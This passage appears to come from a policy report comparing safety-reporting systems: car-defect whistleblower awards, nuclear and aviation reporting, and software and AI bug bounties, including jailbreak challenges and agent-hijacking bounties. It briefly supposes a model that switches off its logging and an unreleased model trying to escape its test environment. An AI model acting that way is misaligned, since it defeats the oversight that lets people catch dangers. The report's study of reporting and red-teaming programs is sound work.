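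Ford proposed that NHTSA presume any confidential channel protects employees from retaliation. NHTSA declined, because the details of a report can reveal who made it even if the company is never told the name. This problem is likely to be common with technical AI safety concerns, since only a few people may have seen the result being reported.

### Why NHTSA could prove the case

Kim's documents were valuable because the recall law depends on what a manufacturer knew and when. A manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, that its vehicles had a safety defect. It also has five working days to correct an earlier report when it gets new information about which vehicles may be affected. NHTSA therefore needed evidence that Hyundai and Kia had known about a safety defect before they reported it, rather than an estimate of how many people the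 engines would injure. Unlike a broken engine, a report written for managers can show what those managers knew.

Kim could also explain the documents. He told NHTSA some critical facts it hadn't known about the quality strategy team, and described how the team fitted into the Korean parent company's decisions about both brands. He gave several interviews over the following years and supplied more documents. His information helped NHTSA disprove some of Kia's claims about why it hadn't recalled its cars earlier.

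NHTSA had its own investigators, who could judge whether the fault was dangerous and had disagreed with Hyundai about that before Kim arrived. Without technical staff, the agency might have accepted the company's argument that a knocking noise gave drivers enough warning.

NHTSA could also check for the defect without relying on Kim's word, because failed engines contain broken parts that any competent engineer can examine, and owners' repair claims show which model years fail most. If the old cleaning process had been the only cause, engines built after April 2012 should have failed much less often. But Hyundai saw claims rise for 2013 and 2014 model-year cars. This fits Kim's view that the first recall was too narrow, though it doesn't prove that the design was at fault. Hyundai still blamed debris in 2017, and some debris may have remained after the new cleaning process.

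The AI engineer might have equally good documents, such as the test logs and an early draft of the safety report. Proving a violation would also require a legal duty to disclose the result and an agency, or an award office for AI, with staff who can read the logs. Repeating the test could be harder too, because an AI company can withdraw or retrain a model, and then nobody outside can check the version that switched off its logging. Hyundai couldn't prevent outside checks of the half a million engines its customers already owned.

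### About 300 submissions and one known award

NHTSA received about 300 submissions from potential whistleblowers between the law's passage in 2015 and the final rule in 2024. That count included some that came by letter, by telephone or through the form that car owners use for complaints. Kim's is the only award listed on NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* web page. The page still says that whistleblowers don't need a special form, which the 2025 rule changed, so its list of awards may also be out of date.

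As with tips to the SEC, an accurate tip to NHTSA can earn nothing. If a tip leads a manufacturer to recall dangerous cars promptly, there may be no penalty and therefore no award, even though this is the best outcome for drivers. NHTSA expects only one or two cases a year to bring in more than $1 million, and in some years it has had none. The program could therefore save many lives while paying almost nobody, and Kim's case doesn't show whether it catches most of the serious defects that employees report.

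Unusual circumstances helped his case succeed. He worked on the team that decided recalls, the fault affected more than 1.6 million vehicles, and NHTSA describes the result as one of the largest enforcement actions in its history. An employee at a small parts supplier with weaker documents might fare much worse. NHTSA hasn't published how many of the 300 submissions proved true or how many of the people who sent them lost their jobs.

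It is also unclear whether the prospect of money influenced Kim. He went to Washington eight months after Congress created the award, when NHTSA had never paid one. Moon's *Hyundai Engine Defect Whistleblower Instructor Kim Kwang-ho "Reported for Customer-First Value"* reports that he later told investigators at South Korea's anti-corruption commission he had wanted to end illegal practices in Hyundai's handling of recalls. He might have gone to NHTSA even with no chance of payment. His $24.3 million award is most likely to influence employees who heard about it afterwards. NHTSA expects about 50 submissions a year, up from an average of about 33, but has no dedicated whistleblower office to handle them.

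## Nuclear plants and aviation: safety reporting without cash awards

Kim took his documents to an agency whose engineers could understand them. American nuclear workers can do the same at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, and pilots can report hazards to NASA. Instead of paying for reports, these agencies offer things such as confidentiality, a reply or protection from a penalty.

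### How a nuclear worker reports a problem

Most problems at a nuclear plant go into its corrective action program, where staff log faults in equipment and procedures. Staff who would rather not involve their managers can go to the employee concerns program, the plant's internal hotline. Duke Energy's *Nuclear Safety Concerns* lists a phone number, an email address and a web form for its program, and gives the NRC as another option. Dominion Energy's chief nuclear officer said in The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021) that every nuclear plant has such a program.

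No regulation requires nuclear companies to have an employee concerns program. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) only expects companies to make employees feel free to raise safety concerns. For companies that have a program, it suggests putting the office where people can visit discreetly, giving anonymous reporters a way to learn the result, and letting people appeal it. It also suggests comparing the number of concerns raised internally with the number taken to the NRC. If internal reports fall while reports to the NRC rise, workers may have stopped trusting the company.

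The NRC encourages workers to tell their employer first, but they can go straight to the agency at any time. They can call a hotline staffed 24 hours a day or talk to a resident inspector, an NRC employee who works at the plant. According to NRC guidance for workers, a coordinator confirms the details with the worker and normally sends an acknowledgement within 30 days. A board of NRC staff then judges how much the problem matters for safety and decides whether to inspect the plant, open an investigation, refer the matter to another agency or ask the company to respond. The NRC aims to settle simpler technical concerns within six months. Unlike many companies with hotlines, it sends the worker a report of its conclusions.

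If the AI engineer worked at a reactor and the missing result came from a cooling pump test, a resident inspector could ask for the test records and look at the pump that afternoon.

If the NRC thinks it appropriate, it asks the company for a written evaluation of the concern, after considering any objections from the worker. This could discourage workers from reporting, because the people who dismissed the concern the first time may get to answer it again. The NRC has to check their answer, which it can do only because it employs people who understand reactors.

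### What the NRC's figures show

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Each allegation usually contains one to three separate concerns. From 2012 to 2016, the NRC received far more, between 450 and 600 a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *TVA's Nuclear Allegators*. The drop could mean that plants became safer, that they got better at handling concerns themselves, or that workers became less willing to report, and the totals don't show which.

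Employees, contractors and anonymous people at reactors and fuel plants sent the NRC about 186 allegations in 2024, or roughly 70% of the total. This estimate comes from the NRC's counts for each site, because its chart of who sent the allegations has no percentages. (The NRC assumes that anonymous reporters work at the site.) The other allegations came mainly from private citizens, NRC staff and companies reporting on themselves. Companies submitted 48% of the concerns about deliberate or careless violations. For operating reactors alone, the NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received* lists 159 allegations from people on site in 2024 and 134 in 2025.

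The NRC substantiated 18% of reactor allegations in 2024. For hospitals, fuel plants and other users of radioactive material, the rate was 39%, with some concerns still open. The five-year averages were 22% and 47%. The reactor figures are well below the 44% at the median corporate hotline. This may be partly because retaliation, one of the most common complaints to the NRC, is hard to prove. Plants may also fix the most obvious faults internally, leaving the agency with the disputed ones. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that nuclear workers are less reliable.

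The NRC treats an unusually high number of allegations as a warning in itself. It looks more closely at a two-reactor plant if people on site submit more than three times the median number for all plants. In 2024, the median was three, and the Saint Lucie plant in Florida had 20, up from four the year before.

Inspectors interviewed about 75 people in Saint Lucie's operations department and concluded that senior managers had made most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns to their own chain of command. The 12 people they interviewed in other departments felt free to raise concerns, though most hesitated to use the employee concerns program. Follow-up inspectors found no new problems in March 2025, and allegations fell to two that year. At Quad Cities in Illinois, which also exceeded the threshold, inspectors talked to 179 people and found the environment for raising concerns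 adequate, so a surge in allegations justifies an inspection but doesn't prove that a plant punishes people who speak up.

### Retaliation at nuclear plants

Saint Lucie's own program received no complaints of retaliation in 2024, while the NRC received six. A third of the people who complained chose not to continue with their complaints. The NRC substantiated none of the six, although it had confirmed that operators at the plant were afraid to speak up.

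To get an investigation, a worker has to give facts suggesting that the employer knew about the safety report and punished the worker at least partly because of it. In 2024, 41% of retaliation complaints at reactors met this standard. The NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* lists 20 complaints that met it at operating reactors in 2024 and about nine in 2025. The 2024 figures imply roughly 50 complaints in all that year.

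By the end of April 2025, the NRC had substantiated none of the retaliation complaints from 2024, though most of those that met the standard for an investigation were still open. Of the complaints that met that standard and had closed, 83% closed because the worker withdrew. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report* counts 25 retaliation investigations closed in fiscal 2025 but doesn't give the number that found retaliation.

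Older figures are worse. The Better Government Association's *'Nobody Really Cares'* examined 687 retaliation complaints that nuclear workers filed between 2010 and 2016. The NRC investigated about a third of them and upheld none. If even 5% of the roughly 230 complaints it investigated had been justified and provable, it should have upheld about 11.

Before the NRC investigates, it offers the worker and the employer mediation, and if they settle, it normally drops the matter. In 2024 it made 18 such offers, and eight led to an agreement to mediate. A company that pays to settle with a worker who has a good case is therefore usually left out of the NRC's retaliation figures. The NRC also can't reinstate workers or make employers pay lost wages. Its *Backgrounder on Allegations* tells workers to seek those remedies from the Labor Department within 180 days.

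### Millstone in the 1990s

Millstone, then a three-reactor plant in Connecticut, already had an internal reporting channel when George Galatis, an engineer there, found a problem in March 1992. Spent fuel from reactors stays hot and has to sit in a pool of cooled water. According to TIME's *Nuclear Warriors*, Galatis needed to order a replacement part for the pool's cooling system, so he looked for the heat calculations in a safety report and found none. The plant had been putting 23 million BTUs of heat into a pool whose safety analysis covered 8 million.

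Galatis pushed for a meeting with the head of licensing, then wrote to a vice president and later to the company's president. The plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, set up task forces and hired consultants. TIME reports that two consulting firms agreed with him. So did a retired NRC official, who at first questioned Galatis's motives but later suggested that the company reward him. Northeast changed how it moved the fuel but did not change the cooling system. Its vice president for nuclear engineering, Eric DeBarba, said that the calculations were too cautious and called the dispute a legitimate difference of professional opinion. In July 1995, the company asked the NRC to approve the improvements that Galatis had wanted for three years.

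According to TIME, Millstone's bonus system favoured people who didn't raise expensive safety problems, though Northeast said it had other bonuses for those who did. An internal document from 1996 reported that 38% of employees didn't trust management enough to raise concerns willingly. About two dozen employees claimed that the company had fired or demoted them for reporting safety problems, and the NRC fined Northeast in two of those cases.

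The external channel did badly too. According to TIME, Galatis found documents showing that NRC officials, including inspectors at the plant, had known since at least 1987 how Millstone moved its fuel and had done nothing. When he took his allegations to the NRC, an investigator discussed them with Northeast. The agency later called this an inadvertent breach of confidentiality. After Galatis petitioned the NRC in August 1995 to suspend the plant's licence, a spokeswoman told a newspaper that the agency "could have stopped them earlier", TIME reports.

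An NRC review group then examined ten years of complaints at Millstone, and NRC (1996) summarised its findings. The group found that Northeast's managers had known about every one of the problems, often from the company's own studies, and had let them continue. Some NRC staff had regarded allegations as a burden that kept them from more important work. The group also found that the vast majority of the concerns had little safety significance. Many others involved potentially important problems with procedures or quality checks, and a few mattered for safety. A channel meant to catch rare dangers may therefore have to handle many minor complaints.

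By then, all three reactors had shut down. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) made fixing the internal channel a condition of restarting any of them. Northeast had 60 days to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns and preventing retaliation. It also had to hire an outside organisation, subject to the NRC's approval, to oversee the plan. The overseer would:

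- have free access to the site
- check the technical reviews of employees' concerns
- investigate claims of harassment where necessary
- survey the staff
- report to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least every quarter.

The last requirement meant that Northeast couldn't soften a report before the regulator saw it. If a worker brought a concern to the overseer, the overseer had to encourage the worker to tell the company or, failing that, the NRC. If the worker refused to do either, the overseer would pass the concern to the NRC.

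Northeast chose Little Harbor Consultants. The contract barred the firm from any further work for Northeast for a year after the order ended, so that it had no incentive to report favourably in the hope of more work. Northeast added staff to the concerns program and reorganised it into three steps: receiving, sorting and investigating concerns. One reactor restarted in July 1998. Six months later, Travers's *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1999) recommended ending the oversight, citing good survey results and a substantial fall in allegations to the NRC. The NRC's *Commissioner Merrifield's Comments on SECY-99-010* (1999) approved the recommendation, partly because the company planned to keep commissioning outside audits.

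Little Harbor had given Northeast good marks by then, but doubts remained about how people had lost their jobs. That same January, the NRC's chairman ordered an independent review of the 1996 dismissals at Millstone, according to the agency's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999). The NRC's inspector general had questioned how the agency handled the dismissed workers' complaints.

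The review group had counted an average of 42 allegations a year from Millstone. On-site sources sent two in 2024 and two in 2025. The older figure covers more kinds of source and a third reactor that has since closed, and allegations have fallen across the industry, so the order doesn't account for the whole drop. Modern Power Systems' *NRC recommends $2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations* describes a proposed penalty of $2.1 million, the agency's largest at the time, which Northeast didn't contest. The order, by keeping the reactors shut, gave the company a much stronger reason to change than the fine did.

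### NASA's reports without names

American aviation has a reporting system designed to share safety warnings across companies. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots but not TWA's.

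The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has technical expertise but no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. The FAA pays for the program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of cabin crew describes what happened and gives their name and contact details on a separate part of the form. NASA's analysts, who have worked in aviation, read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They stamp the date on the part with the name, return it to the reporter and keep no copy. They remove other identifying details before adding a report to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, such as two airports with confusingly similar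 radio beacons, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

The stamped slip is the reporter's reward. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it can still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
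- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The FAA also can't use the report itself as evidence against the pilot, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. Pilots can file as many reports as they like, and most never need the protection.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year and has received more than two million since 1976. It warns against using them to calculate how often anything happens. Reporting is voluntary, several people may describe the same event, and pilots have the strongest reason to file when they think the FAA has noticed a mistake. Suppose 1,000 aircraft stray from their assigned altitude every year and 200 of the pilots file reports. If the FAA then installs software that detects every deviation, 500 might file. Reports would rise by 150% though flying was no more dangerous. A fall in reports could be equally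 misleading if pilots had stopped trusting NASA to keep their names confidential.

The reports are better at showing how things go wrong. One clear account of a confusing chart may be enough to get it changed, without anyone having to prove that the pilot's employer did anything wrong.

### Boeing's Speak Up channel

NASA's system works best for mistakes in flying and maintaining aircraft. A factory worker who thinks a manufacturer is hiding defects needs a different channel. Boeing's main internal channel is Speak Up, which takes reports about safety, quality and misconduct.

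After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress told the FAA to convene an expert panel on the company's safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed over 250 people. It published its findings in February 2024, seven weeks after the plug in an unused doorway blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Employees weren't sure which of several reporting systems to use, and some doubted that the company would protect them from retaliation. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up but had more work to do.

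The experts also looked at the Boeing employees who approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. They do some of the same work as the NRC's resident inspectors, but Boeing pays them. The company had reorganised their management to protect them from interference. The experts thought that this helped, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

Some employees had already taken their concerns outside the company. John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's factory in South Carolina until 2017, said the company had lost track of defective parts, some of which might have ended up in aircraft. An FAA inspection in 2017 confirmed that Boeing couldn't account for at least 53 of them. Boeing said it had dealt with the problem, and denied Barnett's claim that it had retaliated against him. He died in March 2024, before a judge ruled on that claim.

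Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told the FAA and then a Senate committee in 2024 that workers had forced together sections of the 787's body, leaving gaps that could weaken it over time. He said managers ignored his warnings, threatened him and moved him to another aircraft program. Boeing called his claims about the 787 inaccurate. It said it had put the aircraft's body through 165,000 simulated flights without finding fatigue, and that it strictly prohibits retaliation. An FAA engineer with the test data would have a better chance than a senator of determining who is right about the gaps.

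In spring 2024, Boeing said that Speak Up reports had risen by more than 500% from a year earlier. It also promised people who used the channel better confidentiality and more updates. The increase came straight after the blowout, when managers were urging staff to report, so it doesn't show how much of the earlier distrust had gone. Data on how many reports Boeing confirmed, and what happened to the people who sent them, would be more useful.

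In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA said that in one case a Boeing employee pressed one of the company's FAA-authorised staff to approve a 737 MAX that didn't meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed fines and continuing to strengthen its safety culture. The alleged pressure came before most of Boeing's changes to Speak Up, so the case isn't evidence that those changes failed.

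### What takes the place of money

Resident inspectors make reporting easier rather than more rewarding. A nuclear worker can show an inspector a faulty valve without hiring a lawyer, copying documents or guessing which law applies. Inspectors also find problems that nobody reports. Of the substitutes for money, this one depends most on a regulator with technical staff, because an inspector who can't read a test log can do little more than hear complaints. Millstone shows that expertise isn't enough, since the inspectors there knew about the fuel but the NRC didn't act until an engineer embarrassed it in public.

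Protection from penalties helps only people who fear a penalty for their own mistake. It would help a colleague who had accidentally switched off the logging, but not the AI engineer, who broke no rule. It shouldn't protect a manager who deliberately left the result out of the safety report. The protection also has no value unless a regulator would otherwise detect and punish the mistake. The body that receives the reports can be separate from that regulator, as NASA is in aviation, but it needs its own experts to recognise which reports describe a serious hazard.

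Deleting a reporter's name is easy, but it is harder to remove other identifying details without also removing those that explain the danger. NASA's analysts can do this partly because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes. An AI test may have only a few witnesses, so the details that explain the danger could also identify the reporter. The NRC normally has to disclose a worker's name to investigate that worker's complaint of retaliation.

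Acknowledging a report takes little work, but giving an answer that persuades an expert takes more. Galatis might have stopped pursuing his concern if the NRC or Northeast had shown him a calculation proving that the pool was safe. An agency needs engineers at least as good as the person asking if it is to produce or check such a calculation. NASA avoids this problem by not promising a verdict on each report, although it publishes lessons from the reports in a monthly newsletter.

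None of the four makes up for a lost salary. That matters less to a pilot who files a confidential report and flies again the next day than to an engineer who accuses an employer of hiding a defect.

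## Bug bounties for software and AI models

Most people who report bugs for money don't work for the company that made the software, so they have no job there to lose. A bug bounty gives them a reason to report a flaw privately to the maker instead of selling or publishing it. Netscape ran the first recognisable bounty in 1995, for a trial version of its web browser, according to *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* by Sophos, a security company that has had its own public bounty since 2017.

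### From a private report to a published fix

A program's rules define which products people may test, which flaws earn money, and what testers must leave alone, such as customers' data. Testing someone else's system can break computer-crime law, so the maker usually offers a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue people who follow the rules in good faith. Many makers receive reports through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd.

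The person who finds a flaw sends the maker a private description of it, with steps for repeating it. The maker's staff acknowledge the report and try the steps. If they see the same result, they rate how serious the flaw is, which usually determines the payment. They then repair the flaw and publish a notice so that users know to update.

On 4 May 2020, researchers at Code White, a German security company, told Sophos about a flaw in its firewall that could have let attackers run their own code on it. Sophos reproduced the flaw within 14 hours and sent customers a first fix the same day. Code White reported a possible way around the fix on 16 May, and Sophos released a second fix five days later. In coordination with Sophos, Code White published its account in July, ten weeks after its first report.

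The free program curl, which transfers data over the internet, has about 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its maintainers rate flaws as low, medium, high or critical. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, writes in *curl bug-bounty stats* that when they still paid for reports, a low-severity flaw earned roughly $500, a medium one $2,500 and a high one almost $5,000. Curl's policy is to publish every report after dealing with it, including the ones it rejects. Few corporate hotlines could do that, because people use them to accuse others.

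### Checking a flaw by repeating it

A reproducible flaw is easier to judge than a claim about a company's conduct because the evidence is in the product. If the steps in a report reproduce the flaw, it doesn't matter whether the sender is anonymous, holds a grudge or only wants the money. Nobody could check the AI engineer's claim about the missing test result by repeating a set of steps.

Reproducing a flaw doesn't show how serious it is, though. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that uses AI to search open-source code for security flaws, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and following the advice in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability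 it described. So 11% of the reports identified a vulnerability, and 91% identified a real problem of some kind.

Checking a report also takes far longer than sending one. Stenberg (2026) estimates in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. Sophos engineers once spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce a vivid report before discovering that the sender had made it all up.

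### How many reports are valid

Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 reports it has received since 2017, or 19%. The rest include duplicates, false alarms, flaws that were already public and flaws outside the program's scope. Duplicates describe real flaws that someone else reported first, so more than 19% of the reports were accurate, but Sophos doesn't say how many more. The average payment was about $450. The company offered up to $80,000 in 2025, but its largest payment that year was $8,000.

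curl's record is more detailed. Stenberg, who posts as bagder, counted 520 reports in the bounty's first six years. Of these, 78 (15%) were vulnerabilities, 104 (20%) were ordinary bugs and 11 (2%) were "AI slop", his term for AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. The other 327 were wrong or irrelevant in various ways.

*AI bug bounty in 2026* reports that submissions across HackerOne's whole platform rose by 76% in the year to March 2026, while the share that described real vulnerabilities stayed at 25%. The number of real reports therefore also rose by 76%, so the article's conclusion that the increase was almost entirely noise doesn't follow. For every 1,000 earlier reports, 250 of them real, there would now be 1,760, of which 440 were real. Staff would have 570 more bad reports to reject, but they would also learn about 190 more vulnerabilities.

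Calculating a surfacing share from these figures would also require a count of the flaws that the makers' own engineers and tools found first.

### Why curl stopped paying

From April 2019 to January 2026, curl's bug bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg considered it a success until the reports got worse. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of submissions in mid-2025 were AI slop and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. He suspected that AI had also misled many of the people whose reports looked human.

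At a 5% success rate and $500 for a minor flaw, a report earned its sender an average of $25. That is little money for a day of reading code, but AI could write a convincing report in minutes. Senders lost almost nothing if they were wrong, but maintainers still spent hours on their reports.

Stenberg first tried to keep paying bounties while discouraging low-quality AI-generated reports, according to LWN, a news site about open-source software. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Mocking them in public helped a little. The project ended payments on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'".

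Bounty money can't fully explain curl's report numbers. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and those projects' report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the same year.

Reports dropped sharply in February 2026, perhaps partly because curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. It moved back on 1 March, still without paying bounties, and the reports returned.

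| Period | Paid? | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to spring 2025 | Yes | About 7 a month | 15% |
| Mid-2025 | Yes | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| April 2026 | No | One every 20 hours | 15 to 16% |

The April 2026 percentage comes from daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that, as of October, invented reports had been practically gone since the spring, though every recent report had involved AI to some extent. Better AI models probably improved the reports more than the end of payments did, since the people who had been sending slop could now find real bugs with the same effort.

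Google's experience suggests that money still attracts bad reports. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its bounty for open-source software, as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google said that automated submissions had risen significantly and that the vast majority were invalid. It didn't say how many described made-up flaws and how many described real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. Most of curl's reports in 2026 weren't vulnerabilities either, but Stenberg still calls them typically accurate. Google directed some researchers to a separate program that pays for security improvements instead of reports.

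The curl project still received plenty of reports after it stopped paying for them. According to Stenberg, it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, nearly as many as in almost seven years of the bounty. In the first six weeks without rewards, no reporter asked about the money. Bounties may still have been useful before 2026, when finding a flaw took days of skilled work and few people would have done it without pay.

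The curl maintainers' time is now the scarce resource. They announced that they would take no vulnerability reports in July 2026, according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. In his weekly email of 24 October, Stenberg said he was receiving about ten new reports a day. Two days later the project began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026) admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws. Handling reports in public was reasonable for curl, which hadn't published a high-severity flaw since October 2023, but it would be much less reasonable for a method of getting weapons advice out of an AI model.

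### What AI developers pay for

OpenAI opened a bounty for ordinary security flaws in April 2023 but excluded problems with the content of its models' answers. OpenAI's reason, given on the program's page and quoted by TechTarget, was that model safety problems aren't separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. OpenAI had rewarded reports of 409 flaws by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and the bounty pays up to $100,000, according to DIGIT.

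That month OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security flaws. It covers:

- text from a third party that hijacks a user's AI agent, a model that can act on the user's behalf, and makes it leak private information or do something harmful
- other actions by OpenAI's agents that could plausibly cause material harm
- leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, including information about how its models reason
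- ways to evade account bans and similar controls.

A hijacking method must work at least half the time. Models respond differently from one attempt to the next, so a single success is weak evidence. Suppose staff try each method ten times and pass those that succeed at least five times. A method that works 30% of the time has a 15% chance of passing, and one that works 60% of the time has a 17% chance of failing. With 100 attempts, both errors become rare.

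The public program excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. Google also left jailbreaks out of the bounty it opened for its AI products in October 2025. OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through a private program. In July 2026, it turned its biology bounty into a continuing program and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). To win it, someone must find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on every question in a set of dangerous questions. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) describes an earlier round that used five questions. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign a nondisclosure agreement.

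Anthropic has used bounties to test safeguards before releasing them. It has mainly tested Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block questions and answers about topics such as chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in the first test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers took part and that four teams earned $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks.

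The two tests used different versions of the filters, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, the first result could easily have given Anthropic too much confidence. When nobody wins a bounty, the safeguard may be strong, or someone able to break it may not have tried yet.

Anthropic ran another round later in 2025 on an updated version that it hadn't yet deployed, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. In May 2026 it opened a previously private bug bounty to the public, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne*. In the next table, the maximum payment for Anthropic's 2025 round comes from Plushcap's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and the one for OpenAI's safety bounty comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

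| Program | Who may enter | Main target | Maximum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | The public | Ordinary security flaws | $100,000 |
| OpenAI safety bounty | The public | Hijacked agents, leaks and account abuse | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 |
| Anthropic's 2025 round | Invited researchers | Universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safeguard | $25,000 |

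OpenAI's top payment for reporting a hijacked agent is less than a tenth of its top payment for reporting a security flaw. Someone who finds a way to make an agent leak users' data therefore has a reason to report it as a security flaw, although OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two bounty programs.

### What testing the product can't reveal

Outsiders can miss rare behaviour even in a product they are free to test. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, it would do it about 1,000 times a day when performing a million tasks a day, but someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. Anyone who did see it would struggle to show it to others, and OpenAI reserves its highest safety payments for problems that staff can reproduce consistently.

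Outsiders can't tell from a product whether managers skipped a review that the company's own rules require, or whether an unreleased model has tried to escape its test environment. A developer can give outsiders early access, as Anthropic did with its filters, but the developer then chooses what they see and when.

Employees do know such things, but a bounty is a poor way for them to report them. OpenAI's announcements of its safety and biology bounty programs invite researchers and don't mention staff. Companies commonly bar their own employees from bounties because an engineer could plant a flaw and have a friend report it. Outsiders may also be tempted to abuse a bounty. In 2022 Sophos paid $20,000 for a report of a flaw and later found that attackers had already been using it. The timing and the reporter's apparent location made Sophos suspect that the reporter was connected to the attackers,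 but it couldn't prove this.

Even if the AI engineer could enter a bounty programme, the report would go to the company the engineer is accusing, as it would through the hotline. A safe harbour for testing a product also wouldn't cover copying internal test logs.

### What the developer can keep quiet

A developer that runs its own bounty decides what is in scope, who takes part, how serious each flaw is and what the public is told. According to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, OpenAI's 2023 rules told finders to keep the details confidential until its security team authorised disclosure, typically within 90 days. That wording does not specify what happens if the company wants to wait longer.

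Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a working jailbreak for biology questions could help someone build a weapon. But depending on its wording, a nondisclosure agreement could stop a researcher from telling anyone that the jailbreak still works six months later. Developers could mostly avoid this conflict by withholding the methods but publishing how many people tried, how many succeeded and how long each repair took. HackerOne's account of the February 2025 challenge gives the numbers of attempters and successes. OpenAI's total of 409 rewarded security flaws does not show how many reports it rejected or how many flaws it left unrepaired.

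### Legal protection and independent reporting

A company's safe harbour covers only testing the company has agreed to. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. The policy also may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, which isn't obviously a security question.

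AI researchers also risk losing their accounts, because testing a safeguard often means asking for things that the developer's terms of use forbid. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. A company might reasonably worry that people with bad intentions would pose as researchers. The proposal would let independent bodies, such as universities, help decide who qualifies, so that a developer couldn't exclude researchers just because they are critics.

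*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programs that cover much more than security, and a shared centre that would send each report to everyone affected by the flaw. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, and a bounty run by the first company gives it little reason to warn the second. The centre would also keep its own record of when each developer learned about a flaw, which would make a long delay harder to hide.

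The centre would need a large technical staff. Although curl's maintainers know their own code well, they could barely keep up with ten reports a day. The centre would receive reports about many companies' models, and would depend on those companies for the access needed to check some of the reports.

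## Raising concerns inside OpenAI and Anthropic

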